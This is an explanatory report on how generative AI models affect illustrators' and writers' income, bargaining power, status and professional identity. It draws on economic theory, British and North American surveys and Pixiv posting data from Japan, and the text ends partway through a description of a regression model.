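# Generative AI and the loss of scarce creative skills: work, status and self-esteem among illustrators, designers and writers

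## What a scarce creative skill gives its holder

Generative AI models produce new text or images from a written request, after being trained on very large collections of existing writing and pictures. As of late 2026, an image model can turn two sentences into a finished-looking illustration within seconds. It can also work from a reference picture or in a familiar style, add legible lettering and redo one part of an image on request. Text models can draft, translate, shorten and rewrite texts as long as a book. The results are uneven, and somebody still has to choose one and take responsibility for it. But clients who had to hire an illustrator, a copywriter or a translator for ordinary work a few years ago can now often get something usable for almost nothing.

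Illustrators, designers and writers rely on scarce expertise, a skill that clients need and few people have, usually because it takes years to learn. This expertise gives them status and self-esteem as well as an income. A cheap substitute can take away all three, and sometimes people lose status and self-esteem even when their income doesn't fall.

### One book cover

Suppose a publisher's art director asks an illustrator to paint the cover of a new novel. The illustrator will probably work from a written brief. Writers & Artists warns in *The Book Cover* that illustrators rarely get to read the book itself. If the publisher is Penguin, the designer will hope to have the final art within two months.

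A scarce creative skill earns its holder a fee, and also recognition if their name appears in the book. On Reedsy, a marketplace where authors hire publishing freelancers, a cover design cost $880 on average in 2025, and most jobs fell between $625 and $1,250. These figures come from Reedsy's *Book Cover Design Costs* (2025), which draws on more than 9,600 of the site's own jobs. Credit isn't automatic. In *Book Illustrations*, the Australian Society of Authors advises illustrators always to keep their moral right of attribution, the legal right to a credit. In *Picture Books 101 Behind-The-Scenes*, the picture-book illustrator Debbie Ohi pleads with authors to name the illustrator whenever they post about a book.

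Being picked by an art director also gives an illustrator evidence of her ability. Illustration has no licensing exam, so she learns whether she is good largely from who hires her. Penguin tells aspiring illustrators that a publisher chooses them because they fit the project. Steady commissions therefore keep confirming that she can do the work. When they stop, she loses that confirmation and cannot easily tell whether the market changed or her work got worse.

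### Why scarcity raises pay, and what automation does to it

In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2024) compare two American jobs. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost any adult can learn the first quickly, while few people can do the second and airlines cannot fly without them. Controllers' pay depends on that need as much as on the rarity of their skill, since a rare skill that nobody wants earns nothing.

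Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when a machine takes over part of a job, the effect on that premium depends on which part it takes. The usual view is that the worker loses in proportion to how much of the job goes. Their theory has two main assumptions. The first is that a worker with expertise *e* can do any task of difficulty *t* as long as *e* ≥ *t*, and no harder task. The second is that whoever holds a job must be able to do every task in it that a machine does not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

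In the theory, a worker can hold a job if its hardest task is within either their own expertise or the ability of machines. Once machines can do that task, people well below the old standard can hold the job. If automation takes over a job's expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and the wage falls. If it takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Total output always rises in the theory, but so does the number of people whose expertise has become redundant, and no advance in automation leaves everyone better off.

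Autor and Thompson's running example, retold for general readers in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), is a pair of clerical jobs that computers changed over the same decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their real hourly pay rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, and their employment fell 32%. Stock systems and scanners took over inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, leaving them the counting and shelving. Their pay fell 13% and their employment rose 175%. Across 303 American occupations, an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in wages. A task counts as expert if its written description uses rare words that belong to one particular field. The data stop in 2018, before generative AI.

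In a hypothetical city, 100 cover illustrators each make 30 covers a year at $1,200 per cover. Halving the fee would lead publishers to buy four times as many covers. Software then cuts the hours an illustrator spends on each cover by a quarter, so each illustrator can make 40 a year.

In one version, the software does the drawing. People with a good eye who never learned to draw can do the rest of the job, and the trade grows from 100 people to 300. In the other, the software does the scanning, file preparation and invoicing. The job becomes drawing all day to a high standard, which 25 of the original 100 cannot sustain.

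| Invented figures | Before | Software does the drawing | Software does the routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trade | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| Covers per person | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Covers sold | 3,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Fee per cover | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Income per person | $36,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |

The head counts of 300 and 75 are simply assumptions; the fees and incomes follow from them.

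The result for drawing depends heavily on publishers wanting four times as many covers. Autor and Thompson similarly assume that a fall in price raises the quantity sold more than proportionately, and they acknowledge that saturated demand could also reduce employment. If the publishers in the example wanted 3,000 covers at any price, 75 people could make them all, but 300 would compete for the work, and both the fee and the number of people working would fall. A publisher needs roughly one cover per book however cheap covers become, so this outcome seems more plausible for covers, whereas demand for web graphics or product descriptions may have more room to grow.

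Under the theory, the remaining tasks are also still done by people who do the job for pay. This is reasonable for a warehouse, where somebody has to lift the boxes, but less obviously right for illustration, because an art director who can write the prompt herself may not hire anyone. The new entrants are then clients, who are not counted as illustrators earning $24,000.

Another objection is that models of this type compare the economy before and after a change but neglect the transition. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises them for assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. The transition is what matters most to someone who spent fifteen years learning to paint.

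Until recently, drawing was hard to automate because programmers had to spell out every step of a task before a computer could do it, and nobody can spell out the steps to a good cover. Autor and Thompson quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell." Models that learn from examples do not need the steps, so this protection has largely gone. One illustrator, in the comments under The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), thinks the exposure began earlier and blames Adobe. He recalls that by 1995 advertising agencies had salaried art directors who could not draw but put together illustrations on a computer. That is one man's memory, but it matches the drawing column of the table quite well.

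The same task can be expert work in one occupation and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. So the same tool can help an established illustrator and harm a junior one, or the reverse, and we can only find out which from data.

### Too many entrants, and a few very high earners

The example started with illustrators on a comfortable enough $36,000. Real creative labour markets look different, and did before image models existed.

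CREATe's *New Report* (2024), a University of Glasgow survey of 1,451 artists, found that visual artists in Britain whose main occupation was art earned a median of £12,500 a year from self-employment, a little over half of full-time pay at the minimum wage. Many had second jobs, 46% of them outside the creative field. The median had fallen 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image models good enough to compete with illustrators only arrived in 2022, so nearly all of that fall must have other causes; the report lists Brexit and the pandemic among them. Design Week's *Illustrators' Survey 2019/2020 reveals continued financial struggle of profession* reported that 60% of illustrators working full time made no more than £20,000 a year, and that over half worked mainly on commissions under £500.

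Average earnings hide large differences between artists. In 2024, 56% of the British artists in Visual Artists Ireland's *Artists Livelihoods Report* (2026) made less than £5,000 from selling art, and 13% made more than £15,000. American figures are higher, partly because the official wage data leave out the self-employed, but they also vary widely. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00* gives a 2025 median of $55,490 for fine artists, a category that includes illustrators, and a tenth earn $144,210 or more.

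The economist Sherwin Rosen offered the standard explanation for the highest earnings in "The Economics of Superstars" in 1981. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, Rosen noticed that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, although most customers can barely tell them apart. Françoise Benhamou's *Artists' labour markets* gives two reasons. First, a lesser talent is a poor substitute for a greater one. For example, few readers would accept two mediocre novels in place of one good one. Second, reproduction lets one person serve an enormous audience, since printing a million copies of the best cover costs no more than printing a million of the tenth best. Together, these two effects let someone with a small advantage in quality capture most of the market.

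Easy entry creates the difficulty at the bottom. Benhamou notes that a diploma signals little in the arts and reputation counts for much more, so nothing stops people from trying and there is a lasting oversupply. In *Creativity as Labour*, the sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger (2014) gives two distinct reasons why people keep entering.

One explanation is that the work has non-monetary rewards. Artists want to do the activity for its own sake, and they value the autonomy and the esteem that success brings. These rewards affect their behaviour. Benhamou describes a model by the economist David Throsby in which artists who get a raise in their day job work fewer hours there, because they need less time to pay for their art. Frey (2019) finds that artists are considerably more satisfied with their work than other people, despite lower incomes, and attributes this to intrinsic motivation and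 autonomy.

Menger's other answer is that people misjudge their chances, and almost have to overestimate them to start at all. Nobody can know at twenty how good an illustrator they will become. They find out on the job, by comparison with others, in a field where a fifth of the people get roughly four fifths of the success.

Illustrators' reasons for accepting low pay affect how we value what AI may take from them. If an illustrator accepts it because she loves drawing, the gap between her income and what she could earn elsewhere roughly measures what drawing is worth to her. If she instead expects to be famous at forty, the gap is the income she gives up for a chance at fame. Most people presumably have both motives, and pay data alone cannot separate them.

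One dissenting view is that little of this needs special explanation. Randall Filer, whose work Benhamou summarises, used the 1980 American census and found that artists earned only about 10% less than similar people in other jobs, with a lifetime gap below 3%. Later studies found a larger earnings gap, and its size depends heavily on who counts as an artist. A broad definition includes salaried people with steady incomes, while the British surveys recruit through artists' organisations and tend to reach freelancers.

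*Artistic Labor Markets* (Menger, 2006) describes how industries that run on short projects leave much of the business risk with workers. If a publisher stops commissioning covers, freelance illustrators lose work, but redundancy statistics don't record the loss because nobody was dismissed.

### Status, self-esteem and professional identity

The non-monetary rewards include status, self-esteem and professional identity, which discussions of AI tend to conflate. Status is the respect and deference a person gets from others, such as clients, peers or the public. Self-esteem is her own judgement of her worth. Professional identity is the part of her sense of who she is that comes from her occupation and skill. These often change together, but one can change without the others.

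Status among peers can fall without a loss of income or self-esteem. Bob Staake, an American illustrator, recalls in a comment under the same Daily Cartoonist article that he bought a Mac in 1994 and then spent years defending digital work to fellow illustrators, who thought he pushed a button and got a finished picture. He evidently couldn't count on the respect of some of his peers. Yet he says his career was very lucrative and calls himself in many ways a pioneer, which suggests that his self-esteem hadn't suffered.

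A person's self-esteem can fall even while others still admire their work. An illustrator might see a model produce in ten seconds something she thinks is as good as her best work. Her clients have not noticed, and her order book is full. She still calls herself an illustrator and has no other word for what she is, but she thinks less of being one.

A scarce skill can also be part of its holder's identity. She might move into a well-paid job supervising a company's generated images, where colleagues defer to her judgement and she is pleased with how she does the work, yet after a year hesitate when a stranger asks what she does. In his doctoral thesis on British designers, *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work*, Mark Dowsett (2026) uses the term "signature skills" for the abilities that people have put the most time into and so identify with most closely. For creative workers,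 coming up with the idea is typically one of these. A job can stop requiring such a skill without becoming noticeably worse to an outsider.

Illustrators can apparently believe that their work is worth more than they are paid for it, and still enjoy it, while losing confidence. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026) surveyed 403 illustrators, of whom only one in five said plainly that they felt fairly paid. More than 320 added comments on what clients fail to understand about pricing, and the magazine found none who doubted what their work was worth. The respondents chose to take part, however, and illustrators who thought their work worthless would probably not have answered. An annual survey with 1,500 respondents worldwide, reported by The Daily Cartoonist, found that enjoyment of the work had held steady, but that most respondents had experienced anxiety or a lack of confidence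 that affected their careers. Reports of anxiety and other mental health problems were higher in 2024 than during the pandemic. Darren Di Lieto, who wrote the survey report, attributed this to money.

### Putting identity into the sum

Economists usually measure a worker's loss as lost income, perhaps adjusted for effort. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed in 2000 that a person's sense of who she is should enter the calculation as well. The reference entry *Identity economics* summarises their later application to workplaces: a worker's self-image as a jobholder, and her ideal of how to do the job, can be a major incentive in their own right. A simple version of the formula is

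U = u(y) − e + I − t × d

where U is her utility, or how well off she is by her own lights; u(y) is what her pay is worth to her; and e is the effort the job costs her. The conventional sum stops there. I is what she gains from being, in her own eyes, an illustrator. The last term is a penalty: d is the distance between what the job has her do and what she thinks an illustrator ought to do, and t is how much that distance bothers her.

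In another invented case, an illustrator earns $36,000 a year and has for years turned down an office job that pays $41,000. If she understood her choice, everything else about illustration was worth at least $5,000 a year to her. She then loses her commissions to image models and takes the office job. A survey of earnings would record a $5,000 gain, but she is worse off by her own ranking because she has ended up with the option she used to reject.

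The formula also applies to someone who stays. Many clients now offer post-editing, which is correcting machine-generated text or images, usually for a lower fee than creating them. Even if the fee stayed the same, d would rise.

None of this gives identity a reliable price. The choice behind the $5,000 might have reflected hope of a breakthrough instead of attachment to the craft, which is Menger's problem again. *Akerlof and Kranton on Identity in Economics* (2004) criticises treating identity as one more item in a utility function. A practical version of that objection is that the formula treats her identity as fixed. People change their idea of what an illustrator is, as Staake's colleagues presumably did about Photoshop, so d can shrink again without any change in the job. The formula doesn't account for how long that takes or who manages it, but it is still a useful reminder of what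 an income figure leaves out.

### Four kinds of loss

Four different losses can follow when a model becomes able to do what an illustrator, translator or writer does.

The most familiar loss is paid work, as when a publisher uses an AI-generated cover instead of hiring an illustrator. Economists call it displacement when paid work moves from a person to a machine, even if the person does not lose the whole job. For freelancers, displacement is usually partial. An illustrator might get eight covers this year instead of twelve, or the same twelve at a lower fee. Researchers can measure this loss from invoices and marketplace records, but those records alone cannot establish that AI was the cause.

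Creative workers can lose the part of their work they value without losing income. An illustrator might have as many jobs as before, but spend half of them repairing the hands in somebody else's generated pictures. Before ChatGPT came out, Dowsett surveyed 209 creative workers about AI tools and found them more uncomfortable with AI generating original creative output than with its use in any other part of the process. Few would miss invoicing if a tool took it over, though that would also displace some of their labour.

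An illustrator can lose other people's regard even if she keeps her work and the work itself doesn't change. Clients who have seen what a free model does may conclude that illustration was never difficult, or suspect her of having used a model when she did not. Whether they are right about the difficulty makes little difference to her. Because this loss depends on what people believe about the technology, it can happen well before the technology can do what they think it can, and it can affect an illustrator whose own clients have never used a model.

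The prospect of future loss affects people who have not yet lost anything. Illustrators train for years and expect to earn from that training throughout their careers, so a 30-year-old with a full order book may reasonably think that her training has lost much of its value. She may be anxious, stop improving her skills or start retraining because of this forecast. Students face the same decision but have invested less in training. Staake writes that he no longer has a clue what to tell the young people who ask him for career advice. Such forecasts can be wrong. A survey in which most illustrators fear for their income measures how common that fear is, and later data are needed to check whether their income falls.

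## Illustrators in Britain and North America

Redundancy statistics miss freelancers, so researchers mostly have to ask illustrators what they have lost to AI. Britain's Association of Illustrators ran a survey in 2026, and nearly half of respondents said they had lost work to AI. The same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a survey of professional visual artists, about 70% of them in the United States or Canada. Nearly all respondents disliked generative AI, and most never used it.

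Neither survey used a random sample, and the percentages probably overstate how common the losses are. But respondents also described how their work has changed, which helps explain how an illustrator can lose status while she still has plenty of work.

### Lost commissions

Of the association's 549 respondents, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. These figures and the others below come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of coverage in the British trade magazine The Bookseller.

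| What illustrators reported in 2026 | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Had lost work to a client's use of generative AI | 46% | all respondents |
| Earned less from illustration over the past 12 months | over 50% | all respondents |
| Saw that income fall by more than half | 22% | probably those whose income fell |
| Received AI images in a brief or mood board | 62% | all respondents |
| Had a client ask them to trace, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% | all respondents |
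| Faced pressure to lower their fee | 31% | all respondents |
| Had a client ask for faster delivery | 27% | all respondents |
| Lost at least £2,500 to AI in 12 months | over 50% | those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the sum |
| Lost at least £5,000 | 40% | the same people |
| Lost at least £10,000 | nearly 25% | the same people |

The survey's online questionnaire, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, let people skip any question not marked as compulsory, so "all respondents" may mean somewhat fewer than 549 people.

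The 46% includes anyone who has lost at least one job to AI, so an illustrator who lost a single small commission two years ago counts the same as one who lost her main client. The share will also tend to rise each year even if clients are switching to AI no faster than before, because illustrators who have lost a job to it stay in the count. If the respondents in the two years were comparable, about a fifth of the illustrators who had not lost a job to AI by 2025 (14 of every 68) lost their first one during the following year.

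The figure for steep falls in income is ambiguous. The wording in 新京报 most naturally means that 22% of the people whose income fell lost more than half of it, or roughly one in nine of all respondents. It could also mean 22% of all respondents, which is about twice as many.

The figures for how much money illustrators lost are based on the fewest responses. At most about 250 people can have answered, so the "nearly 25%" who lost £10,000 or more were at most about 60 illustrators. Those losses are heavy, since even £2,500 is a fifth of the median British visual artist's income from self-employment.

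These estimates also leave out enquiries that never arrived. One illustrator told Creative Boom that people used to message him on Instagram all the time about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, and that the past year had been "a ghost town." He could hardly estimate what AI has cost him, and he can't be sure that AI is the reason.

Of the respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, against 36% of the others. These figures average 46% only if about 42% of respondents put themselves in the marginalised group, so the comparison doesn't rest on only a few people. But these are raw percentages, and the groups may differ in experience or in the kind of illustration they sell.

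The association itself warns against blaming AI for everything, and also points to a weak economy and long-standing pressure on creative budgets. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) quotes it listing "tighter budgets" alongside lost commissions. The warning is consistent with the fall in British visual artists' earnings since 2010. Martin Kretschmer, who designed the framework for the CREATe survey, says the fall seems to affect all kinds of visual artists, including illustrators, photographers and fine artists.

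A survey in The Daily Cartoonist found that median earnings in 2025 were rising for full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States. But it also found more illustrators taking jobs outside the field, and a median for full-timers can rise because the lowest earners stop working full time. Tim Easley, for example, told Creative Boom that he took a full-time design post because so little was coming in, and Tom Parsons said he got a teaching licence after tiring of clients who never replied. The economist Makridis, who studies American artists, thinks that generative AI may take up more of their time before it changes their pay.

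### How far to trust the 46%

The association recruited respondents through an open link and asked people to pass it on to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. It began its invitation by listing harms from AI, such as reduced fees and imitation of style, and said it would use the answers to support campaigning and talks with government. It also asked people unaffected by AI to respond, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

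Let *p* be the true share of illustrators who have lost work to AI, and suppose that they are *k* times as likely as other illustrators to answer. The survey will then find a share of

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If affected illustrators were twice as likely to answer, a true share of 30% would produce the reported 46%. If they were three times as likely, a true share of 22% would. Either share would still be large for a technology that clients could hardly have used this way before 2022.

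The evidence for a rise since 2025 is weaker. The 2025 figure seems to come from a survey of 5,000 people, about nine times as many as in 2026. Chance alone would almost never produce a 14-point gap between samples this large, but a change in who responds easily could. If affected illustrators were as likely as others to respond in 2025, but 1.8 times as likely in 2026, the reported share would rise from 32% to 46% even if the true share had not changed. Some real increase still seems likely, because the tools improved and losses accumulate, but it could be much smaller than 14 points.

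### The campaign behind the figures

The association had already used such figures politically. On 29 January 2026 it joined four other organisations, for musicians, authors, performers and photographers, in launching a report called *Brave New World?* in London. Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, a note on a later discussion of the report, names Rachel Drury as the report's author. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes the report as built on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) explains that the report draws on recent surveys and published information from the five organisations, so the figure does not come from a new survey.

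Nearly a third of illustrators in the report had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*, which is probably citing the association's own 32%. Among illustrators in the Society of Authors, 37% said that AI had reduced their earnings and 26% reported cancelled or redirected commissions, according to Publishers Weekly. These figures appear to come from the society's January 2024 survey, which Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators* describes. The figures of 26%, 32% and 46% should not be read as a trend over three years, because they come from different groups of people answering different questions.

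Some of the campaign's other numbers need more care. The Independent says that one in three creative jobs is at risk from generative AI, while Graphic Competitions' *Justice For Creators In The Age Of Generative AI* cites the same report as saying that AI has already eliminated one in three. The photographers' press release says their members' income is "down by 142%", which would make it negative. Presumably the average reported loss grew by 142%.

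The campaigners want a legal framework called CLEAR, which would require companies to get creators' consent and license their work before training a model on it. In the association's 2026 survey, 98% of illustrators said that companies should get permission first. In response to *Brave New World?*, the government said that it aims to protect human creativity while letting people benefit from AI, and that it is still talking to creative workers.

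*Brave New World?* also describes a harm that a count of commissions would miss. The picture-book illustrator Chris Haughton asked the image generator Midjourney for a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton, and it produced one. One training dataset contained the cover of his book *A Bit Lost* 88 times. A recognisable style is about the scarcest thing an illustrator can own, since by definition only one person has it, and Haughton can lose that scarcity even if all his publishers keep hiring him.

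### Artists who refuse the tools

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They defined the profession broadly to include illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Anyone who had ever earned money from visual art could qualify. Of those who answered whether it was their main source of income, three quarters said it was.

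Harry Jiang, a researcher and professional illustrator, asked artists in a personal network to share a screening form on social media. Applicants had to show a portfolio or similar evidence, and 343 participants joined this way. The other 35 came through a professional convention or artists Jiang trusted, with no further check. Nobody was paid for the survey.

The screening makes it likely that the respondents are real artists, which an open web survey can't guarantee, but it doesn't make them typical. The researchers acknowledge that a survey advertised as being about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views, and the results suggest it did. About 99% of respondents dislike generative AI, 92% of them strongly.

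In their work, 85% of this group never use generative AI of any kind and 88% never use it for images, but 45% come across AI-generated images in their practice every day. Some tried the tools early on and gave up because the results were unusable. Others had ethical reasons for not using them. One illustrator experimented with Midjourney while it was still in testing, but stopped after learning that the developers had used artists' work without permission.

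Refusing AI takes some effort, because software companies keep adding AI features to programs that artists already use. One graphic designer has avoided updating Photoshop for a long time and still has to keep switching features off. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's software, fearing that the company would train models on clients' work. Artists have also tried to refuse collectively. In May 2023, when image generators were still fairly new, ArtDependence published the open letter *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing*.

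Many artists accept AI for some tasks but not for making pictures. A few of the respondents use a text model for marketing keywords or meeting transcripts. Hohnstadt, an illustrator for thirty years with clients such as Disney and Hasbro, writes in *Is AI Killing Illustration?* that AI makes him "a little nervous". He also discloses that he asked ChatGPT to draft an outline for the essay.

How easily an artist can refuse AI depends on who pays her. Roughly a third of respondents had clients or bosses who encouraged AI, a third had clients or bosses who discouraged it, and a third heard neither message. Most of the artists who were discouraged from using it were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, and those clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Encouragement came more often from employers. One respondent's former boss said that "employees who want a future in this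 company need to embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had reported that it did some things much worse.

Refusing to use AI does not protect an illustrator from competing with it, and 80% of the artists believe that they do compete with it. Their answers about money are more mixed:

| Effect of generative AI | Share of artists who reported it |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities for income | 90% |
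| Less secure job or client base | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less bargaining power as an individual | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter expected turnaround times | 33% |

Although the artists were hostile to AI, 43% gave a neutral answer about its effect on their income, and 65% had seen no change in turnaround times. These answers are some of the most credible in the survey because they go against the respondents' evident feelings. While 90% think that AI has reduced their opportunities to earn, only 54% say that it has reduced their income. For at least a third of the artists, then, the loss so far is mostly one of prospects. One costume designer was planning a doctorate outside art because the current work no longer looked sustainable.

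### Why "good enough" weakens a negotiating position

More artists report a loss of bargaining power than a loss of income. A client's option to use AI is enough to affect the fee, even if the client doesn't use it.

In September 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant gathered accounts from artists for the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*. *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope* argues that businesses turned to using AI for creative work because its output was too often wrong for jobs that demand accuracy. The extract in Briefly explains what artists mean by the "good enough" principle. They worry that clients will settle for pictures worse than their own, and typically don't worry that AI will make better ones.

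Suppose a good illustration is worth $1,500 to a client who could generate a mediocre one for almost nothing. If the mediocre picture is worth $300 to her, the most she will sensibly pay an illustrator is the difference, $1,200. If it is worth $900, the limit falls to $600. The illustrator's work is as good as before, and the client still prefers it. She may even hire the same person at half the fee, a pay cut that won't show up in answers to survey questions about lost commissions.

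This also conflicts with part of the standard account of artists' earnings, in which a less talented artist is a poor substitute for a more talented one. That may still be true of novels and the covers of important novels, but it is less true of a picture at the top of a company newsletter.

Few artists can respond to AI as a group. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38% worked in an industry with organised labour and only 12% belonged to a labour organisation. About a quarter of those who answered thought AI had weakened such organisations, though some of them work in fields that have none.

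### Redrawing the client's picture

Clients have also started to bring a picture when they commission an illustrator. With an ordinary written brief, the illustrator decides what the illustration will look like, and that decision is a large part of what the client is paying for.

Now the client can type the same words into an image model, try twenty versions and pick one. By the time the client contacts an illustrator, the picture already has a composition, colours and a face for the main character, and the client's colleagues may have approved them. The illustrator then corrects the hands, prepares the file for print and perhaps makes the result look less like AI. She is executing a picture that the client originated, which is roughly the reverse of the work she trained for.

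Clients had sent AI images to 62% of the British respondents, but that figure alone is weak evidence of this reversal. Art directors put other people's pictures on mood boards long before AI, and a generated image may also be meant only to suggest atmosphere. The share whom clients had asked to trace, alter or redraw an AI image, 36%, is a better measure, though some of these illustrators presumably refused. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, writes that clients had hired them to copy AI art, whereas 新京报 says only that clients had asked them to.

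Artists who don't use AI can still be asked to work from its output. A 3D artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues does not generate images but has had to "springboard off" ones that clients supplied. Corrêa de Brito reports that comics artists, too, had lost jobs to AI and had found work redrawing or refining its output.

Carrying out someone else's design isn't degrading in itself. In comics, an inker goes over another artist's pencil drawings, and readers and colleagues respect good inkers. But the penciller can draw, knows what the inker is adding and usually shares the credit. A client with a generated image may not know how to draw or what the illustrator is adding. Because the picture looks nearly finished, she may sincerely believe that the creative part is over and only some tidying remains.

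A client who believes that will expect to pay only for tidying and to get the work quickly. This fits the finding that 31% of British illustrators faced pressure on fees and 27% had clients who wanted faster delivery, although the published figures don't show whether these were the same people who had to redraw AI images. Illustrators already had low status, at least in publishing. According to a comment article in The Bookseller, the industry values them less than authors and often leaves them out when it publicises books.

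The resulting loss of status need not damage self-esteem. One comics artist told Jiang and colleagues that it was demoralising to see people not care that AI images "look like crap." The artist was criticising the public's judgement and still seems confident in their own. Neither survey measured self-esteem, but the artists' comments express plenty of stress, fear and a sense of disrespect, and little doubt about their own ability.

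### Proving that a person made it

Until recently, a polished illustration was fairly good evidence that somebody had spent years learning the skill. Image models have made that evidence much weaker, so some viewers now inspect pictures for signs of AI.

An illustrator and designer in the same survey says that people online look at art more to work out whether it is AI than to enjoy it, and describes "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now." Another artist has seen others falsely accused of using AI, fears the same, and now records the making of most pieces as proof. This adds unpaid work for people who have never used AI tools.

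False accusations can be common even when viewers are quite good at spotting AI. In a hypothetical online gallery of 1,000 pictures, 50 are AI-generated. Viewers correctly identify 80% of the generated pictures and wrongly suspect 10% of the others, so they make 40 correct accusations and 95 false ones. About seven in ten accusations are therefore false. If half the pictures were generated, only about one in nine accusations would be false at the same rates. Accusations are therefore especially likely to be wrong in a community where nearly everyone refuses AI.

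Accusations of using AI also do the most harm here. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field because art directors will immediately blacklist the person. That is one respondent's view, and the survey doesn't establish how often blacklisting happens. Others described milder pressure, such as open opposition from most colleagues at a tattoo shop and bans on AI in the areas of conventions where artists sell their work.

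Such penalties make sense for artists. If customers can't tell who uses AI, one person who passes off generated pictures as her own makes everyone else's harder to sell. Punishing her protects the reputation they share. But under the same rules, an innocent illustrator could lose a great deal because of a stranger's guess, and a recording may not reach everyone who saw the accusation.

An artist can therefore gain or lose respect for the same choice, depending on who is judging. Refusing to use AI earns her the trust of her peers and many publishers, but a corporate employer may see it as stubbornness. One illustrator finds that publishing clients strictly enforce a ban on AI, while advertising clients are more relaxed. Someone who works for both has to meet opposing expectations of how a good professional behaves.

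### Customers who want handmade work

Some artists have gained from generative AI. An illustrator and traditional printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers" and had shown that people care more about handmade things than one would think. Many of another illustrator's carefully chosen clients come partly because the work involves no AI. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports from conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025 that some illustrators and agencies thrived that year, partly because of AI, as clients sought visible brushstrokes.

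In the survey, 17% were positive about the future of their career and 61% were negative. Only 1% thought that AI had helped their career to grow. The optimists usually believed that customers would keep valuing human work, that the disruption in their field would pass, or that they could adapt. Some said they had been lucky. One graphic designer and illustrator now survives on a single freelance contract, which is so specialised that it would be hard to replace. Without it, they would be "completely out of luck."

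Demand for handmade work makes human authorship scarce, rather than skill at drawing. Customers are paying for a picture made by a person, which a model can't supply however well it draws. An artist who records her process to defend herself against accusations of using AI can also show the recording to buyers, making it part of what she sells.

Many clients don't care who made a picture. Someone who buys a print from an artist at a convention has met her and may well want something made by her, but a company that needs a picture for tomorrow's newsletter mostly cares about having one. The survey respondents who sell directly to the public often describe customers who reject AI. But illustrators have traditionally earned much of their income from commissions, where the people who see the work don't choose who makes it.

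## Illustrators in Japan and China

On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which could draw convincingly in the style of Japanese animation and comics. A month later, about a fifth of new illustrations on Pixiv, the largest website for sharing this kind of art, were AI-generated. Pixiv has a dated record of every picture posted and every time a viewer saved one, so researchers can see what illustrators did after the launch without relying on those who chose to answer a survey.

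Two recent surveys in Japan cover illustrators' income, which Pixiv's records don't include. In China, game companies were offering illustrators much lower-paid work by early 2023.

### Comparing illustrators with comic artists

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied about 10.5 million Pixiv posts from April 2021 to March 2023. Pixiv's users range from beginners to professionals, and most draw characters from existing franchises such as Pokémon. Artists earn nothing directly from posting a picture, but viewers who like their work may pay for a monthly subscription or commission a picture.

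Other image generators already existed in October 2022, but Pixiv users tagged about 360,000 posts with NovelAI's name and only about 11,000 each with DALL-E's and Midjourney's. In November 2022, AI produced 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics. These figures rely on labels that Pixiv requires artists to add, backed up by its own detection software.

Established artists made very few of the AI images. Of those who had posted before the launch, fewer than 0.5% switched to posting mainly AI work. Newcomers who used AI each posted about 15 times a month, while the average established illustrator posted 1.6 times. The study is therefore mostly about how people who draw respond to newcomers who use AI.

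Illustrators might have posted less that autumn for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers compared them with comic artists. Suppose illustrators go from 100 posts to 81 while comic artists go from 100 to 90. The comic artists' fall stands for whatever affected the whole site. Illustrators then post 10% less than they would have if they had followed the same path, 81 instead of 90. The study makes this comparison across all artists and months with the equation

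log E(Y) = β × (illustrator, after launch) + a + f

where Y is the number of posts an artist uploads in a month, a allows for some artists always posting more than others, and f allows for changes in the popularity of the franchise they mostly draw. The effect of the launch on illustrators is β.

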